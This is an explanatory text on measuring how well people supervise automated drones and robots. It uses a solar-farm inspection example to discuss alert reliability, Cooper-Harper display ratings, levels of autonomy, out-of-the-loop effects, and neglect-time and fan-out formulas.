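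False alarms do not always have this effect. In one experiment with false alarms in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored the warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. In one study, false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Since we can't calculate a supervisor's behaviour from the predictive value alone, an evaluator should log how many alerts the supervisor checks and how soon, and test separately whether she notices failures herself.

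### A rating scale from test pilots

Counts of hits and false alarms measure how well the system performs one function, but not whether the supervisor has the information she needs to plan a route or can act on it in time. To assess this, the evaluator can ask her to rate the support she gets on a scale that test pilots developed for aircraft.

George Cooper, a NASA scientist, published the first version of the scale in 1957. Its worst grade was "unprintable", for an aircraft whose motions might be too violent for the pilot to escape. The version that became standard is in Cooper and Harper (1969), *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*. Cooper and Harper argued that flight performance, like mission success, can hide a poor design. A pilot can fly a wide range of aircraft equally precisely, but a bad one leaves the pilot less attention for other duties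 and for planning ahead. Pilots using their scale therefore consider performance and effort together.

The pilot answers three yes/no questions in order. If the aircraft is not controllable, it gets a 10. If it is controllable but the pilot can't achieve adequate performance with a tolerable workload, it gets a 7, 8 or 9. If performance is adequate but the aircraft needs improvement, it gets a 4, 5 or 6. If it is satisfactory without improvement, it gets a 1, 2 or 3. The pilot chooses the exact number using short descriptions, which differ mainly in how much the pilot has to compensate for the aircraft's faults. Each rating applies to a particular task, and normal flight needs a separate rating from flight after a failure.

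Cooper and Harper called the number a shorthand for the words and warned engineers against treating it like a measurement in metres. A 6 is worse than a 4, but the difference between them may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 2. Averages can therefore be misleading. An average of 5 can come from five pilots who all rate an aircraft 5, in which case it has a problem they agree on, or from a group split evenly between 2 and 8, in which case the evaluator needs to find out why they disagree.

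Even a clear rating doesn't settle whether to buy an aircraft. Cooper and Harper describe an airline pilot who rated some configurations 5 and 6 for landing, which meant that he found them acceptable as a pilot. He later remarked, speaking for his management, that his airline would refuse anything worse than 4.5.

### The version for unmanned vehicles

A drone supervisor doesn't feel how an aircraft handles and may never use a joystick, so the Modified Cooper-Harper scale for Unmanned Vehicle Displays (MCH-UVD) keeps the original scale's flowchart and ten ratings but uses them to rate the display. An early version from 2006 used technical terms that some operators struggled to understand. Donmez and colleagues rewrote it in plainer language and arranged it around the mission. The supervisor answers whether she can complete the task safely, whether the display helps her do it, and whether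 it helps her change the plan. She can skip the last question if the mission needs no replanning. If she answers "no" to a question, she chooses from a set of specific problems. Three "yes" answers lead to the two best ratings.

| Outcome | Rating | Diagnosis | Example at the solar farm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task cannot be completed safely: redesign is mandatory | 10 | Flawed information retrieval | The display does not show battery levels |
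| | 9 | Action confusion | "Recall" appears to have worked but needs a second click |
| Display does not aid the task: problems require improvement | 8 | Poor attention direction | Clutter hides a warning that a drone is off course |
| | 7 | Poor task switching support | After freeing one drone, she cannot see what changed on the others |
| | 6 | No information aggregation | Thermal pictures and panel locations are on separate screens |
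| | 5 | Inefficient action implementation | Changing a route takes four menus |
| Display does not aid replanning: problems warrant improvement | 4 | Insufficient decision aiding | Nothing shows whether a new route would drain the battery |
| | 3 | Inflexible decision support | The software suggests routes, but she cannot enter a deadline |
| Display is acceptable | 2 | Good, with negligible deficiencies | She would prefer a larger font |
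| | 1 | Excellent | She does not have to make up for any fault in the display |

Within each group, problems with getting information rank as more serious than problems with analysing it, deciding or acting, because the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Donmez and colleagues illustrate the worst ratings with accidents. Their example of a 10 is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, in which the displays did not show operators that a relief valve had failed. Their example of a 9 is the 2006 crash of a Predator B drone in Arizona. Two consoles looked almost identical, but the lever that controlled the engine on one controlled the camera on the other. When the pilot switched consoles, the camera setting became the engine setting and shut the engine down.

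The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* illustrates a rating of 8. Shortly after the ship left Bermuda in 1995, its GPS lost the satellite signal and began estimating the ship's position. The only visual sign was a tiny indicator on a cluttered display, and a brief alarm sounded in the chart room, away from the officer on watch. About 35 hours into the voyage, the ship ran aground off Nantucket. The case is an 8 rather than a 10 because there was a warning, but the result was no less serious. The order of the ratings is a sensible guess about severity and can be wrong in a particular case, since having to go through four menus is a nuisance in routine operation but could lead to the loss of a drone in an emergency.

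### Rating one display

Suppose our supervisor has just finished a morning's inspection with the software that raised 67 alerts. The evaluator gives her the flowchart straight away, while she remembers the details. She answers "yes" to the first question, since she could see every battery and bring every drone home. She answers "no" to the second. The display helped her find faults, but each thermal picture showed only a serial number, so she had to look up the panel's position on another screen 67 times. She then reads the four descriptions and chooses a 6.

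She also had to open four menus to reroute a drone, which matches a rating of 5, but the scale allows only one rating. The evaluator should therefore ask her to explain her 6 and then go through the other descriptions. In the experiment by Donmez and colleagues, 60% of participants reported further problems that their chosen rating did not cover.

The rating doesn't reflect the software's biggest weakness, that 49 of the 67 alerts were false. The scale covers alerts that come too late to direct attention, but none of its ten descriptions covers information that is clear, prompt and wrong. If the designers put the pictures and positions on one screen and removed the extra menus, she might give the display a 2 even if just as many of its alerts were false. Some participants in the experiment complained of slow vehicles and imprecise flight paths, which the scale didn't cover either. Pina and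 colleagues recommend using the scale to find key problems and adding other measures and more detailed feedback.

### Does a worse rating mean a worse display?

Donmez and colleagues tested the scale on 60 people, nearly all of them students. Half supervised the single drone searching for ships, and half supervised four ground robots searching a warehouse for victims. In each half, 15 people used the general scale and 15 used a specific version reworded for their mission, so that "complete the mission task" became, for example, "locate victims". Each participant practiced for 12 minutes, worked for 15 minutes while an experimenter judged how often they misused the interface, and then rated the display.

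| Display and scale | Acceptable (1–2) | Warrants improvement (3–4) | Requires improvement (5–8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, general | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Drone, specific | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Ground robots, general | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Ground robots, specific | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Nobody gave a 9 or a 10. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two displays or between the general and specific scales.

The ratings did differ by misuse. Of the 44 people with few or no misuses, 34 (77%) put the display in one of the two better groups, compared with six of the 16 (38%) who made some or many. The statistical model gave an odds ratio of 6.16, which means the odds of a better rating were about six times as high for people with few or no misuses, although the share who gave one was only about twice as high. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.89 to 20.09, so there is good evidence of a link but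 little certainty about its strength.

Donmez and colleagues conclude that displays that lead to more misuse also get worse ratings, and treat this as evidence that the scale is valid. In a shorter 2010 version of the study, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues call the evidence "preliminary" but draw the same conclusion. The data don't support that conclusion, because they link each person's misuse to that person's rating. Each participant used only one display, and people using the same display disagreed widely, with individual ratings ranging from 2 to 8 and a median of 4 for both displays.

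The link has several other possible explanations. Someone who learns slowly or is frustrated may make more mistakes and also blame the display. Seeing a participant struggle may have affected the experimenter's judgement of misuse, and no second observer is reported to have checked it. The ratings were not significantly related to overall mission success, which the experimenter also judged, so it is less likely that people simply marked the display down for a poor result. The scale may well measure how well a display suits the person using it, which would be useful, but that would not show that it can rank displays.

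Comparing the two displays couldn't prove that the scale works or that it fails, because the displays served different missions and nobody had established independently which was better. The lack of a difference between their scores may mean that the displays were equally good.

A proper test would compare one display with versions made worse in known ways. At the solar farm, one group of supervisors could use the normal display, a second group a version without battery levels, and a third a version with four extra menus. If the scale works, most people in the second group should choose 10 and most in the third should choose 5. A fourth version, with a clear but inaccurate list of faults, would show whether supervisors detect wrong information. The test should also use the scale's final wording, because the 2008 experiment did not test the final version of rating 7, poor task switching support.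 In that experiment, rating 7 was "change blindness", a failure to notice changes, and the researchers replaced it after nobody chose it.

The case for using the scale as a prompt is stronger. Of the 57 participants who found any deficiencies, 86% said the scale had helped them do so, and 32% said they could not have recognised the problems without it. These are opinions, though, and there was no comparison group without the scale. The 2010 paper acknowledges that the scale may be no better than an expert inspection. Even after the rewrite, 43% of all participants found its language too technical.

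A scale rewritten for a specific mission may reveal problems that a general one misses. In nine comments, people using the specific scale for ground robots said it was hard to judge distance or the robots' orientation from the camera picture. No user of the general scale mentioned either problem, and one praised the display for "accurate judgment of distance". The specific scale takes time to write and needs updating when the mission changes, and 16 of its 30 users complained that it was too long, compared with three users of the general one. For a solar farm that runs the same inspection every day, the effort would probably be worthwhile even if the only benefit were that supervisors discussed panels and batteries instead of "information aggregation".

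## Describing the level of autonomy and testing its effects

The right display for the solar farm depends on how much the drones do by themselves. A supervisor who chooses which panels to test needs pictures and positions. If the software chose the panels and sent out the electrician, she would mostly need to know when it was choosing badly, and she would get less practice at choosing. So before evaluators can test how autonomy affects her, they need a way to describe the level of autonomy, meaning how much the system decides and does without a new human decision.

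A system's level of autonomy does not measure its intelligence. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani, 2020) quotes Clough, who devised one of the scales it reviews. He observed that bacteria are quite autonomous, while his three-year-old daughter was very smart but mostly not autonomous.

### Ten ways to handle a low battery

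Sheridan and Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Atyabi and colleagues list its ten levels in short form. The examples apply these levels to a drone whose battery runs low halfway along a row.

| Level | Who decides and acts | At the solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | She notices the battery and flies the drone home |
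| 2 | The computer offers alternatives | It lists every landing pad within reach |
| 3 | It narrows the choice | It lists the two safest pads |
| 4 | It suggests one action | It recommends the north pad |
| 5 | It acts if the person approves | The drone leaves when she clicks "Yes" |
| 6 | It acts unless the person vetoes in time | The drone leaves after ten seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | It acts, then informs the person | The drone leaves and a message appears |
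| 8 | It informs the person only if asked | She finds out if she opens the flight log |
| 9 | It informs the person only if it decides to | She hears about it only if the software rates it important |
| 10 | It acts and ignores the person | The drone leaves and she cannot stop it |

Like Cooper-Harper ratings, the levels are ranks with unequal steps between them. Moving from level 2 to level 3 gives the supervisor a shorter list. If she is too busy to answer, a level 5 drone stays out while its battery drains, but a level 6 drone goes home. The drone behaves the same way at levels 7 to 9, which differ only in what it reports to her.

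### Stages, surroundings and the user's role

The scale describes one decision at a time, so it fits a whole system badly. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital computer might make the diagnosis, for example, and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor. Calling the solar farm's search for faults "medium autonomy" would not describe any of its four stages. The drones take the thermal pictures and the software marks suspect panels, so the first two stages are highly automated. The supervisor then decides which panels to test and an electrician tests them, so the last two are manual.

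The stages do not always determine which of two systems is more automated. If one system analyses pictures perfectly but leaves every action to the supervisor, and another analyses little but acts by itself, there is no agreed way to rank them.

Other scales add the difficulty of the job, since holding a course in gusts around a crane is harder than over a flat field on a calm day. ALFUS, a framework for unmanned systems, rates the complexity of the mission and the environment alongside independence from people. Its developers held that autonomy "cannot be separated from its context of mission and environmental complexity" (quoted in Pittman, 2024, *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*). In Clough's chart for drones, level 0 is radio control, level 1 is flying a planned mission, levels 3 to 5 cover coping with faults, and levels 6 to 9 cover cooperation among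 several aircraft.

Such scales can measure ability instead of autonomy. Atyabi and colleagues imagined three underwater vehicles making the same trip, one fully autonomous, one semi-autonomous and one driven by a person. A scale from the Draper Laboratory gave all three the same scores because it rates what a vehicle can do, whether the vehicle or a distant operator makes the decisions. A scale based on mobility, energy use and self-protection distinguished them, but only assuming ideal conditions, such as unbroken contact with the operator.

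For AI agents, Feng and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) and named five levels after what is left for the user to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which uses the levels to grade risk, summarises them. An operator (level 1) directs everything the agent does. A collaborator (2) plans and acts with the agent. A consultant (3) supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver (4) gives permission in specified risky situations, and an observer (5) can only monitor. These names are easy to confuse with those in an older scale by Morris and colleagues, which is based on the agent's role. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) prints the two scales side by side. The "consultant" in the older scale is an AI that helps only when called on, while in the newer one the consultant is the user and the agent takes the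 initiative.

### Classifying the drones

When a drone's battery falls to the threshold the supervisor set that morning, the drone flies home and then notifies her. This behavior is level 7 of 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. On a five-level scale based on the user's role, she is closest to a collaborator, level 2, because she plans the day, shares the work with the software and can take over any drone when she likes.

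Now suppose the farm buys software that plans the whole week's inspections but asks her to approve each launch. The launch is a 5 on the ten-level scale, lower than the battery return, so the new system is less autonomous on that scale. But it is more autonomous on the other scale, because her role has moved up from collaborator to approver, which is level 4. Both classifications are correct, since the first concerns a single decision and the second the whole working relationship. A buyer therefore needs to know which scale and which decision an evaluator means by "level 5" or "level 4".

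The autonomy level of 7 suggests testing whether she notices the message that a drone has gone home, while her role as collaborator suggests testing whether she can take over a drone smoothly mid-flight.

### The level declared and the level in use

Both classifications describe the system as its designers intended it. Pittman points out that a system in operation may be more or less autonomous than its designers specified during development, and that people who encounter it in operation have no way to measure its actual level of autonomy.

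Pittman proposes inferring the level of autonomy from behaviour. An observer records the system's actions as a sequence and compares it with what a human would do, using the edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, a human pilot might approach a panel, hover, photograph it, climb and move on. A drone that does the same but hovers and photographs twice has two extra actions, so its distance is 2. Pittman assigns distances below 2 to level 1, those from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5. He treats the resulting level as a minimum, because observation cannot reveal everything a system could do.

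Pittman outlined the measure but did not test it. Its basic problem is that a different way of flying is not evidence of independence. A drone that needs no human help and flies exactly like a good pilot would score 0, while one flown by a clumsy pilot could reach level 4. The distance also tends to grow with the length of the recording. The method might help identify an unknown aircraft, one of the uses Pittman has in mind, but only after it has been tested on systems whose true level is known.

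An evaluator at the solar farm can use the system's own records instead. Pittman reviews a measure by Meakin (2021) built on the share of changes in the surroundings that a system handles without its supervisor:

$$\frac{\text{changes in the surroundings}-\text{supervisor interventions}}{\text{changes in the surroundings}}$$

If the drones face 40 changes in a morning, such as gusts, glare and low batteries, and the supervisor steps in ten times, the share of changes without an intervention is 0.75. If she misses five of the ten times a drone needs her, the share rises to 0.875. An inattentive supervisor therefore makes the drones look more autonomous, so the evaluator also has to check what happened when she did not step in.

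Counting each kind of decision separately is more informative. Suppose the drones made 60 trips home in a month, and the supervisor, who distrusts the battery gauge, ordered 45 of them herself before the automatic return could start. Three-quarters of the returns were then at level 1, although the designers had declared level 7.

Records can also overstate how much the person decided. Suppose the new planning software asked her to approve 200 launches and she approved them all, mostly within two seconds. The records would show that a person decided every launch. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents face so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They object that levels based on the user's role leave out the mental demands of each role. An approver has to judge every request as an expert would, while remembering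 the agent's plan and what it has already done. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* itself lists meaningless approvals as an open problem at level 4. However, she could also have approved the launches quickly because all 200 plans were good. To find out, the evaluator would have to slip in a few bad plans, such as a launch in too much wind, and see whether she refuses them.

For a software agent, the corresponding counts are how often the user approves an action, how often she interrupts, and how often the agent consults her. Frequent interruptions might come from a careful user or a poor agent, and evaluators cannot tell which from the count alone.

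Researchers' claims about a system's autonomy should be checked against what the system has been tested doing. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, graded the autonomy of 22 AI systems for running online services, based on what their developers had tested them doing rather than what they were meant to do. Fourteen were copilots, which advise a human who then acts. Six could investigate a problem but not change anything. Only two could alter a live or simulated service, both within tight limits, and neither had been compared with an alternative in real operation. The audit covers published tests, so companies may be giving their agents more authority than these results show.

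### Out of the loop

Evaluators care about the level of autonomy mainly because it affects the supervisor. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide for themselves and had lower situation awareness. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels, which left people some part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of awareness to a change from actively working through a problem to passively receiving the answer. A supervisor is "out of the loop" when she is still responsible for the drones but no longer follows what they are doing closely enough to take over.

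One experiment with one task could not show how general this was, and later ones disagreed. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level within a stage, covered a later stage, or both. For each experiment, they ranked the versions by automation and by results, and calculated Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings pair by pair. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the more automated version has the higher result, *D* the number in which it has the lower one, and *n* the number of versions, then without ties

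$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Three versions give three pairs, so tau is 1/3 if the more automated version did better in two pairs and worse in one. Tau is 1 if every increase in automation raised the result and −1 if every increase lowered it.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
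| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people with routine work but made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. The evidence on workload was weaker, as two experiments found that more automation made people feel busier and four found no relation.

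The trade-off was largest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. The average in these experiments was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. A likely reason is that people have to keep up with the situation when they choose the action themselves. If so, letting the solar farm's system go from marking suspect panels to deciding which ones to test would be riskier than improving how it marks them. The −0.90 is based on little evidence, because at least two of the six experiments did not measure recovery.

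The method also discards a lot of information. Many of the original papers did not report the size of their effects, so the researchers worked from statistical significance and treated every non-significant difference as a tie. Tau measures only how consistently automation helped or hurt, so a designer cannot use it to determine whether recovery took two seconds longer or two minutes longer.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) compared automation on either side of that boundary. In the experiment, 204 students directed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students had to judge whether the aircraft would come too close and change a height if so. For the other half, the software changed the height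 itself. In both groups, it missed the same six of 30 conflicts. The students given only highlighting resolved the missed conflicts faster. Six failures in 90 minutes is far more than most supervisors would see, so the experiment may understate how unprepared a supervisor would be for a rare failure.

### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Students who learn a task in an afternoon are poor substitutes for people who have done it for years. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Two tested military personnel, one tested air traffic controllers and one tested airline pilots. More automation improved routine performance for the pilots, worsened it in one of the military studies and made no significant difference in the other two studies. Only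 the study of controllers measured recovery after a failure, and it found no significant effect.

This is a strong objection to applying the meta-analysis to professionals, but it does not show that they are immune. One of the military studies had only six participants and the other had three in each condition, so a real difference could easily have failed to reach significance.

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported a more realistic test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed nuclear operating crews worked through procedures in a full simulator of a power station, while a computerised system automated anywhere from none to nearly all of each procedure. With more automation, situation awareness rose, and neither workload nor the handling of failures changed detectably. By contrast, according to the meta-analysis, more automation should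 lower both situation awareness and workload, and make failures harder to handle.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the failure was a valve that stayed open while the computerised procedures kept working. Better help might well make a broken valve easier to deal with, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the help itself disappears or gives wrong advice. At the solar farm, for example, good software helps the supervisor handle a drone with a broken motor, but may leave her poorly prepared to cope if the software stops marking faults.

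They also disputed the measure of situation awareness. After the scenario ended, crews rated how important various plant readings were. Someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open, and can work out afterwards what happened. There were only eight crews, and the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show the benefit side of the trade-off. The crews' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect, as they reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

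Jamieson and Skraaning rejected the criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and continued to warn designers that the effect lacks support in complex work. They make a good case that automation in service often fails because of a fault in something it depends on, such as a sensor, and seldom just switches off as it does in most laboratory studies. But their experiment does not settle the main question, because the automation never gave wrong advice and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The trade-off seems well supported for novices on simple tasks but unproven for experienced crews, so a farm that plans to automate more should test its own supervisors.

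### Whether to keep levels at all

In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. The Board argued that levels focus attention on the computer, but results depend on how well the computer and its human supervisors work together. The best division of work can also differ between functions and change during a mission, so a single level fixed at the design stage is misleading. People also supervise every autonomous system to some degree, if only by limiting what its software may do. The Board wanted designers instead to state which decisions belong to people and which to machines, in each phase of a mission and at each rank of command, and what they give up with that division.

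Experience in industry supports part of this case. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US aviation regulator on airlines that had written rigid levels of automation into their policies. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and the combinations do not form an ordered scale. Several airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. When a speaker from Schlumberger, an oilfield services company, asked attendees at a 2014 workshop on automated drilling whether they found the levels useful, nobody said yes.

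Levels have been more useful as a shared vocabulary. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites the levels of driving automation published by SAE, an engineering standards body, as an example of a scale that regulators and industry can build on. Jamieson and Skraaning object that these levels leave out emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which also take control of the car. Wickens (2017) defends stages and levels as a tool for designers in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, and argues that simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others would resolve some of the doubts.

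The Board's objections apply mainly to using a level as a label for a whole system. They are much weaker when the level is a design variable, where an evaluator changes how one function is automated and keeps everything else the same. At the solar farm, one group of supervisors could use software that only marks suspect panels. Another group's software would also order the electrical tests unless the supervisor vetoed them within a minute. After several normal days, the evaluator would make the software miss most faults for a day without warning. She would count the faults each group found before and during the failure, and measure other effects such as how long the drones could be left alone and how hard the supervisors had to work.

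Suppose the more automated version finds two more faults on a normal day, because tests start sooner, but six fewer on a day when the software fails. If a proportion *p* of days are failure days, the average gain per day is

$$2(1-p)-6p=2-8p$$

The extra automation finds more faults overall as long as the software fails on fewer than one day in four, which would favour it on almost any working farm. It could be the worse choice if the faults it misses on failure days are the ones that start fires. If a missed fault costs 100 times as much on a failure day as on a normal day, the break-even point drops to about one failure day in 300.

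## How long a system can be left alone and how many one person can supervise

Extra automation also frees some of the supervisor's attention, which she could use to watch more drones. How many more depends on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long she can leave a system alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long she must attend to it to bring it back to that level.

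### Leaving a drone alone

To measure neglect time at the solar farm, the evaluator needs a measure of performance available at any moment, such as useful thermal pictures per minute, and an acceptable minimum. The supervisor sends a drone to a row and leaves it alone. The evaluator plots the drone's useful pictures per minute until it stops or strays, and repeats the trial with other rows, winds and times of day. If the average across trials starts at ten pictures a minute and drops below an agreed minimum of five after 240 seconds, the neglect time is 240 seconds.

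The average curve slopes down smoothly, but a single drone usually works normally until something stops it. If every drone takes either ten pictures a minute or none, an average of five means half of them have already stopped. A minimum average of nine would give a shorter neglect time, with only one drone in ten stopped, and would suit a site where a stopped drone is in danger. The performance measure can also mislead, as in Olsen and Goodrich's example of a robot that approaches its target at full speed while heading into a dead end.

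To measure interaction time, the evaluator times how long the supervisor takes, after turning back to the stopped drone, to get the pictures above the minimum again, say 40 seconds. Olsen and Goodrich divide this time into choosing which robot to help, finding out what has happened to it, planning what it should do, and entering the command. A click log records command entry well, but most of the other parts happen in the supervisor's head.

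Crandall and Goodrich, in *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, measured both curves with 40 people who guided simulated robots through mazes. They defined performance as a robot's speed toward its goal divided by its best possible speed. After helping one robot, participants had to help a second or do two-digit sums, and a computer decided how long they stayed away. Robots under joystick control recovered within a few seconds but stopped almost as soon as the person left. Robots that followed a series of markers on a map took about ten seconds longer to reach their best performance but kept going much longer when left alone. Performance fell for every type of control in more cluttered mazes with more junctions, so a neglect time measured on an empty field will be too long for a busy one.

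### What the robot can do and what the person lets it do

Keeping the supervisor away shows what the drone can do by itself, but in normal work she may return much sooner. Olsen and Wood reported in *Fan-out* (2004) that neglect times measured without users were consistently too long. Videotapes showed that people redirected robots before the robots reached a dead end, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with harder ones. People also watched robots that needed no help, and that time doesn't count as neglect even though the robot is working.

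The result also depends on who is supervising. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), the timing of interventions differed significantly with the operator's level of expertise. The same drones could therefore look less capable under a nervous newcomer than under a relaxed expert.

*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the person thinks it can. Suppose a drone can fly for 240 seconds without help, but its supervisor checks it every 120 seconds. Better software would not let her run more drones until she trusted it enough to check less often. If she instead expects the drone to last 400 seconds, it will spend part of that time stuck. Too little trust and too much trust need different remedies, and a single neglect time doesn't show which one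 is the problem.

Simpler measures provide a check on the curves. Productive time is how long the drone does useful work, and an intervention count is how many times someone steps in. A low count is a good sign only if productive time is high. If one drone spends 60 minutes of a 70-minute trial inspecting and the other ten minutes getting help, over 15 interventions, it is productive 86% of the time. It works for an average of 240 seconds between interventions, which take an average of 40 seconds each.

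### From two times to a number of drones

Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's attention demand as the share of the supervisor's time it takes up. With neglect time *NT* and interaction time *IT*, one drone demands

$$\frac{IT}{NT+IT}=\frac{40}{240+40}=\frac{1}{7}$$

of her attention. Fan-out, the estimated number of systems one person can supervise at once, is the inverse:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1=7$$

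While the first drone flies alone for 240 seconds, the operator can help six others for 40 seconds each and return to the first just as it needs her.

Olsen and Wood use a slightly different formula, which divides activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a drone works after a command, including any work it does while the supervisor attends to it. If the drone keeps inspecting while she gives it new instructions, its activity time is 280 seconds and the fan-out is again 7. If it hovers until she has finished, its activity time is 240 seconds and the fan-out is 6. Both answers fit the same timetable, in which she looks after seven drones and six are inspecting at any moment. An evaluator who compares two published fan-outs should check whether each one gives the number of systems supervised or the number working at any moment.

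To test their formula, Olsen and Wood held races in which eight people each searched simulated mazes with 18 robots available. The simplest robots stopped at every obstacle, a second type bounced off, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles they could sense. The average number of robots active at once was 1.5 for the simplest type, 2.9 for the second and 5.1 for the most capable, and activity time rose in proportion. The interaction time calculated from these figures stayed about the same, as it should have, because all three types used the same interface. On a smaller display that required scrolling, the calculated interaction time rose by 25% to 46%. This is good evidence that the formula can detect a worse interface, but it is indirect, because Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time from the formula and never timed it.

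Designers can also raise fan-out without getting more work done, by slowing the robots down. In another race, the simplest robots had a fan-out of 2.5 at low speed and 0.9 at three times that speed, because a slow robot takes longer to hit an obstacle. If the solar farm's drones flew at half speed and could therefore be left alone for 480 seconds, their fan-out would rise from 7 to 13. Twelve slow drones would then be inspecting at once instead of six fast ones, but they would photograph the same number of panels.

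### When a drone has to wait

A fleet of seven works only if a different drone needs help every 40 seconds, like clockwork. In practice, two drones will sometimes need help together, and one must queue while the supervisor deals with the other. A drone may also wait because she has not noticed that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting, *WT*, to the formula. If a drone waits an average of 20 seconds per interaction,

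$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT}{IT+WT}+1=\frac{240}{40+20}+1=5$$

In an hour, each drone would need help 12 times and spend 48 minutes inspecting, eight being helped and four waiting.

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or piloting experience. Each person supervised four simulated military drones for two half-hour sessions, with seven events requiring a new plan in one session and 13 in the other. Unnoticed needs caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds compared with 35 in the queue. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67% in the busier session. The reduction was smallest with software that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds, so even that much automation left many needs unnoticed.

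The worst results came from software that warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People became absorbed in improving the schedule and neglected drones that needed them at that moment. Only three people used each version, so the ranking is uncertain. The researchers also counted a need as unnoticed when a problem existed and the person was doing nothing, but someone who has stopped clicking may be thinking about the problem.

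The formula tends to underestimate fan-out when most of the waiting is in queues, because it counts every second that a drone waits as a second of the supervisor's time. That is reasonable if she is idle because she hasn't noticed the problem. But when a drone is in a queue, she is busy helping another one, and the formula has already counted that help as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction.

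### One person and up to eight robots

The best-known test of these formulas is an experiment reported in two papers, including *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007). Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in the maze task mentioned earlier, where each lost robot cancelled out one collected object. A person sent a robot to an object, found a named city on a map of the United States as a stand-in for identifying the object on camera, and then sent the robot to an exit. After eight minutes the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. Each person did six sessions, one with each team size and two repeats.

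People collected just under eight objects with two robots and about three more with six, but eight robots brought no further gain. They also lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with smaller ones. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six. The exact number depends on how much losing a robot matters compared with collecting an object.

They then asked whether an evaluator who had seen only one team size could have predicted this. The table gives the average times in seconds and the fan-out each formula produces from them.

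| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 |

The formula without waiting gives an answer that depends on how many robots the evaluator tested. Neglect time more than doubled from the smallest team to the largest, although the robots were identical. People supervising two robots had time to correct every odd turn, which shortened the neglect periods, while people supervising eight intervened less and sent the robots deeper into the maze. (The paper's text gives 2.45 as the formula's answer for two robots, which doesn't match the times it reports.)

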